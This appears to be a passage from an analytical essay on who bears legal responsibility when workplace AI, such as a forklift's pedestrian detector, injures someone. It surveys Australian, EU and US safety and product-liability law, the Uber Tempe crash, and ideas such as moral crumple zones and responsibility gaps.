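The injured man works for an agency. Australian law handles this fairly well because the duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking" and covers workers whose activities that business influences or directs. Laws that tie the duty more closely to employment leave gaps. Amazon chooses the cameras in its delivery vans and sets the scores, but a small contractor employs the driver. A self-employed courier may have no employer, and the safety rules in the EU's Platform Work Directive don't protect him.

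The vendor's secrecy makes it harder for the employer to know what it has bought. Marcin Marciniak of the University of Gdańsk writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that the employer remains responsible for deploying a system, but that dependence on a proprietary product can limit what the employer, workers' representatives and regulators can inspect. An employer might reasonably ask how it could have known about the kneeling problem if the vendor never mentioned it.

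In this case the warehouse could have found out in a morning by having ten people in different clothes kneel in different spots in front of a truck that couldn't reach them. If the network misses half of all kneeling people, the chance that it detects all ten is about 1 in 1,000. Secrecy is a better excuse after an update, or for faults that a buyer would never think to look for, such as a network that fails on one brand of reflective vest. Safe Work Australia's guidance requires a business to review its controls before a change that is likely to bring new risks, such as a software update, but the buyer of a cloud service may not know that the vendor has changed anything.

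Proof is the hardest part, because by the time an inspector arrives, the system may have deleted the images, and the network may be a newer version than the one that failed to detect a worker. How much this matters depends on what a prosecutor has to prove, and two court cases from before AI show how that can vary.

In R v Chargot (2008), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of two companies and a director over the death of a dumper-truck driver buried under his load. Nobody had seen the accident. The judges held that the prosecution had only to show that the work exposed him to a risk, and that the defendants then had to prove they had done everything reasonably practicable. So a British prosecutor could probably win a conviction against the warehouse without learning why the network failed.

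In Kirk in 2010, Australia's highest court quashed the convictions of a farm owner and his company over the death of a manager whose all-terrain vehicle overturned, partly because the charges never specified what they should have done to prevent it. Under the current model laws, the prosecution also has to prove that a precaution was reasonably practicable. A precaution is easy to name for a forklift (keeping to the speed limit). When software assigns work in a way nobody outside the firm can see, a regulator may have to inspect the software to know which precaution to name.

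### New South Wales

The New South Wales Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 addresses this problem. Parliament passed it on 12 February 2026, and according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, it made the state the first in Australia to regulate these risks specifically.

Under the act, a digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Mallesons reports that members of parliament removed the word "software" from an earlier version because it might have covered email. The definition is still very wide, since a spreadsheet formula that assigns Sunday shifts is arguably an algorithm.

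SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state regulator, sets out three main changes:

- The general duty of care now expressly includes ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that the use of digital work systems doesn't put workers at risk.
- A new section, 21A, imposes the same standard on the allocation of work by such a system. The business must also consider whether that allocation creates excessive workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or leads to unlawful discrimination.
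- Union officials who hold a safety entry permit can require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a system relevant to a suspected breach.

The missed pedestrian would come under the general duty. Section 21A would apply if software had assigned the driver so many pallets an hour that he had to drive at the limit. A business only has to consider the listed risks from workloads, metrics and surveillance. But if it considers them, does nothing, and the allocation makes people ill, it may still have breached the main duty in the same section.

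Many commentators argue that the old duty already covered this, and the state's treasurer said the law aimed to put the matter "beyond doubt". According to Mondaq, Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, complained that the law overlooks that fatigue and psychological injury are the same whether a person or a machine assigns the task. That is true of the injury, but the evidence differs. An inspector can ask a supervisor why a picker got 300 items an hour, but needs access to a program's rules and logs to find out why it assigned them.

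Most of the opposition concerns union access. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, writes for the employers' group Business NSW that building firms often run everything through one portal, so a union official investigating work allocation might also see the builder's profit margin, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning. Lander & Rogers, a law firm, warns that officials may need little to "suspect" a breach and can seek access with only 48 hours' notice.

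The power is narrower than these objections suggest. Union officials could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, so the act adds a duty to help them do it. A business need not help if doing so would break another law. Refusing without a reasonable excuse can cost a company up to A$66,770. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* defends the powers, arguing that workers need to see how systems allocate work and that the powers are limited to safety concerns.

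Greenwood's example is still partly persuasive, because an official who has seen a margin can't forget it. The regulator could address this by having the business export only the relevant records, such as a month of braking events and the threshold in use. Business NSW's *Heavy‑Handed AI Rules Set to Slug NSW Business* instead proposed letting only state inspectors look inside systems, and noted that the government had recently appointed 51 more. Inspectors would be less likely to misuse what they see, but they can reach only a small share of workplaces.

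Most of the act is not yet in operation. The parts that let SafeWork NSW prepare guidelines on the inspection power began on 18 February 2026. As of June, SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public comment. The government had not yet set a start date for the rest of the act, which must begin at least a month after the guidelines. Holding Redlich, another law firm, reads the act as allowing the new duties to start earlier than the inspection power. The older general duty applies in the meantime, so the delay matters less for the new duties than for section 21A's list and the unions' new power.

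The act may not last long in this form, because the opposition parties have promised to repeal it if they win the state election due in March 2027. At national level, a review of the model laws published in October 2026 called for a strategy on AI that covers surveillance, work allocation and work intensity, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) by the ACTU, Australia's union confederation. The ACTU also wants unions to be able to act against employers when regulators don't prosecute.

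### The EU's AI Act

The EU sorts AI systems by their intended use, so one forklift camera can come under several sets of rules:

| Use | Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for pedestrians | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Monitoring or scoring the driver | AI Act, high-risk | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Reading the driver's emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
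| Safety component of another regulated product, such as a lift | AI Act, high-risk | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The July 2026 amendments set the later dates. The law firm Cooley says the rules on uses such as employment were delayed mainly because the technical standards were missing.

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or to decide on promotion or dismissal. The provider, the firm that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it and build in logging. The provider must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

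An employer that uses such a system is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties match some of the conditions for effective oversight discussed earlier, but they don't guarantee supervisors any particular amount of time per decision. A supervisor with the required training and authority who receives 456 flags a day could still approve them unread.

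The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also redefine "safety component" as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to the opening recitals, the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A vendor could therefore market a pedestrian detector as a traffic-flow tool, but it should still count as a safety component because its failure would endanger people.

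The exception is less useful against pace-setting software. A program that assigns 341 picks an hour may injure people while working as its designer intended, which is hard to call a "failure" or "malfunction". Such a program is high-risk only if it also fits the description of worker management.

The amendments make it somewhat harder for an AI provider to withhold information when another firm turns its system into a high-risk one. If an integrator sold a general people-counting camera as a tool for scoring workers, the original provider would have to tell the integrator about known limitations and failure modes. The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many lawyers will probably advise this.

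### Suing the vendor

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does give that right, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so which rules apply could depend on when the forklift's software went on the market.

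The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can't escape liability by contract, and a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is liable as if it were the manufacturer.

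A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The man with the broken leg could rely on these presumptions in place of the missing explanation of what the network did.

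A detector that misses 1 person in 100 isn't necessarily defective. If the vendor clearly warned that it often misses people who are kneeling, a court might decide that the warehouse that bought it got what it should have expected. The EU's product liability directive therefore gives vendors a reason to publish their error rates, which also helps buyers. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault, including against firms that use AI.

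### The United States

The general duty clause of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act requires American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can cite more than one firm at a shared site, including one that created a hazard or had the power to correct it. But regulators must prove that the hazard exists, and Washington State's case over Amazon's pace of work shows how difficult that can be when software sets the pace.

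In the United States, injured employees usually receive workers' compensation regardless of fault and in return can't sue their employer, but they can sue other firms, such as the vendor or integrator. The man therefore usually can't sue his employer, even if it contributed most to the collision. Claims over software are also less predictable than in Europe, because American courts differ on whether software counts as a product.

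Penalties are small, with a maximum federal fine of $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025. At $25 an hour, the 22 extra minutes of driving under the warehouse's lower speed limit would cost about $2,300 a year. A manager who cared only about the fine would keep that limit only if the chance of being fined were above about one in seven each year. Higher insurance premiums and lawsuits add to the cost of a violation, but mostly after somebody gets hurt.

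### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that people who operate automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the firms behind it. One of the paper's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

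No reported prosecution under workplace safety law seems to have been based on an AI system's failure to detect someone. The closest case happened on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the street. Uber's paid safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat.

Federal accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had earlier cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

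In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' supervised probation. The outcome looks like a moral crumple zone, since the person with the least influence over the design was the only one convicted.

But Vasquez did have some control. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A fair version of Elish's argument is that Vasquez was at fault but the punishment was still badly distributed, because Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do poorly.

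One way to test whether blaming the operator is fair is to ask whether an ordinary, attentive colleague would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, such a colleague would probably have saved Herzberg's life, though many colleagues would also have become inattentive over thousands of hours. In the warehouse, replacing the driver would have changed almost nothing, because nobody could have stopped in 5 metres at the permitted speed. Dismissing the forklift driver would leave the next one with the same aisle and the same speed limit.

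Safety law works against crumple zones to some extent, since it makes the firm answer for how it organised the work. It has less influence inside the firm, which can dismiss a driver without going to court. Nobody seems to have counted how often employers discipline the operator after an automated system fails, so it is unclear whether crumple zones are common or whether the known cases are just easy to remember.

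Unclear accountability was the most common complaint among managers in the OECD's survey. Many also worried that they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic or that the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. The law in all six countries surveyed is fairly clear that the firm is generally responsible. But managers probably don't know whether their employer will back them if they follow the software when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. An employer could settle much of this with a one-page written policy.

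### If nobody could have known

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. In his view, it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame, so nobody is responsible.

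This argument is convincing for a single output, since no one could have known that the network would miss this particular man on this particular day. But the people involved could have known that it would miss somebody, and the employer decided to rely on it, at a higher speed and without a barrier. Responsibility for that decision doesn't depend on predicting each error, just as a firm that skips brake inspections is responsible for a failure even if it didn't know which truck would fail.

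Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each contribute a little to the harm. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Captains had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had turned them down. The manslaughter case against the operating company, P&O European Ferries, collapsed in 1990 because, under English law, the company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to represent it was personally guilty.

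In 2007, Parliament removed the need for prosecutors to find one culpable person before a company could be convicted of manslaughter. A company in Britain now commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior management played a substantial part in that breach. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue more generally that an organisation that gathers information, deliberates and acts on its decisions can itself be responsible, even if no single member is to blame.

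The same approach suits the warehouse, where the fault lay in the combination of a raised limit, a changed threshold and two unread reports. But shareholders pay the fine, or taxpayers if the employer is a public body, and an injured man may want someone to admit being wrong. A firm can also treat penalties as a running cost, particularly when they are as low as they are in the United States.

Some accidents would still be nobody's fault. Even if the warehouse had kept the old limit, tested the detector with kneeling people and marked off the places where they work, a truck could have hit someone because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Ordinary machines also cause such accidents, for example when a part with an invisible crack breaks. Workers' compensation would still pay the injured person, because it doesn't depend on fault. Under Australia's model rules, the employer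 would still have to review its precautions once it identified the new hazard.
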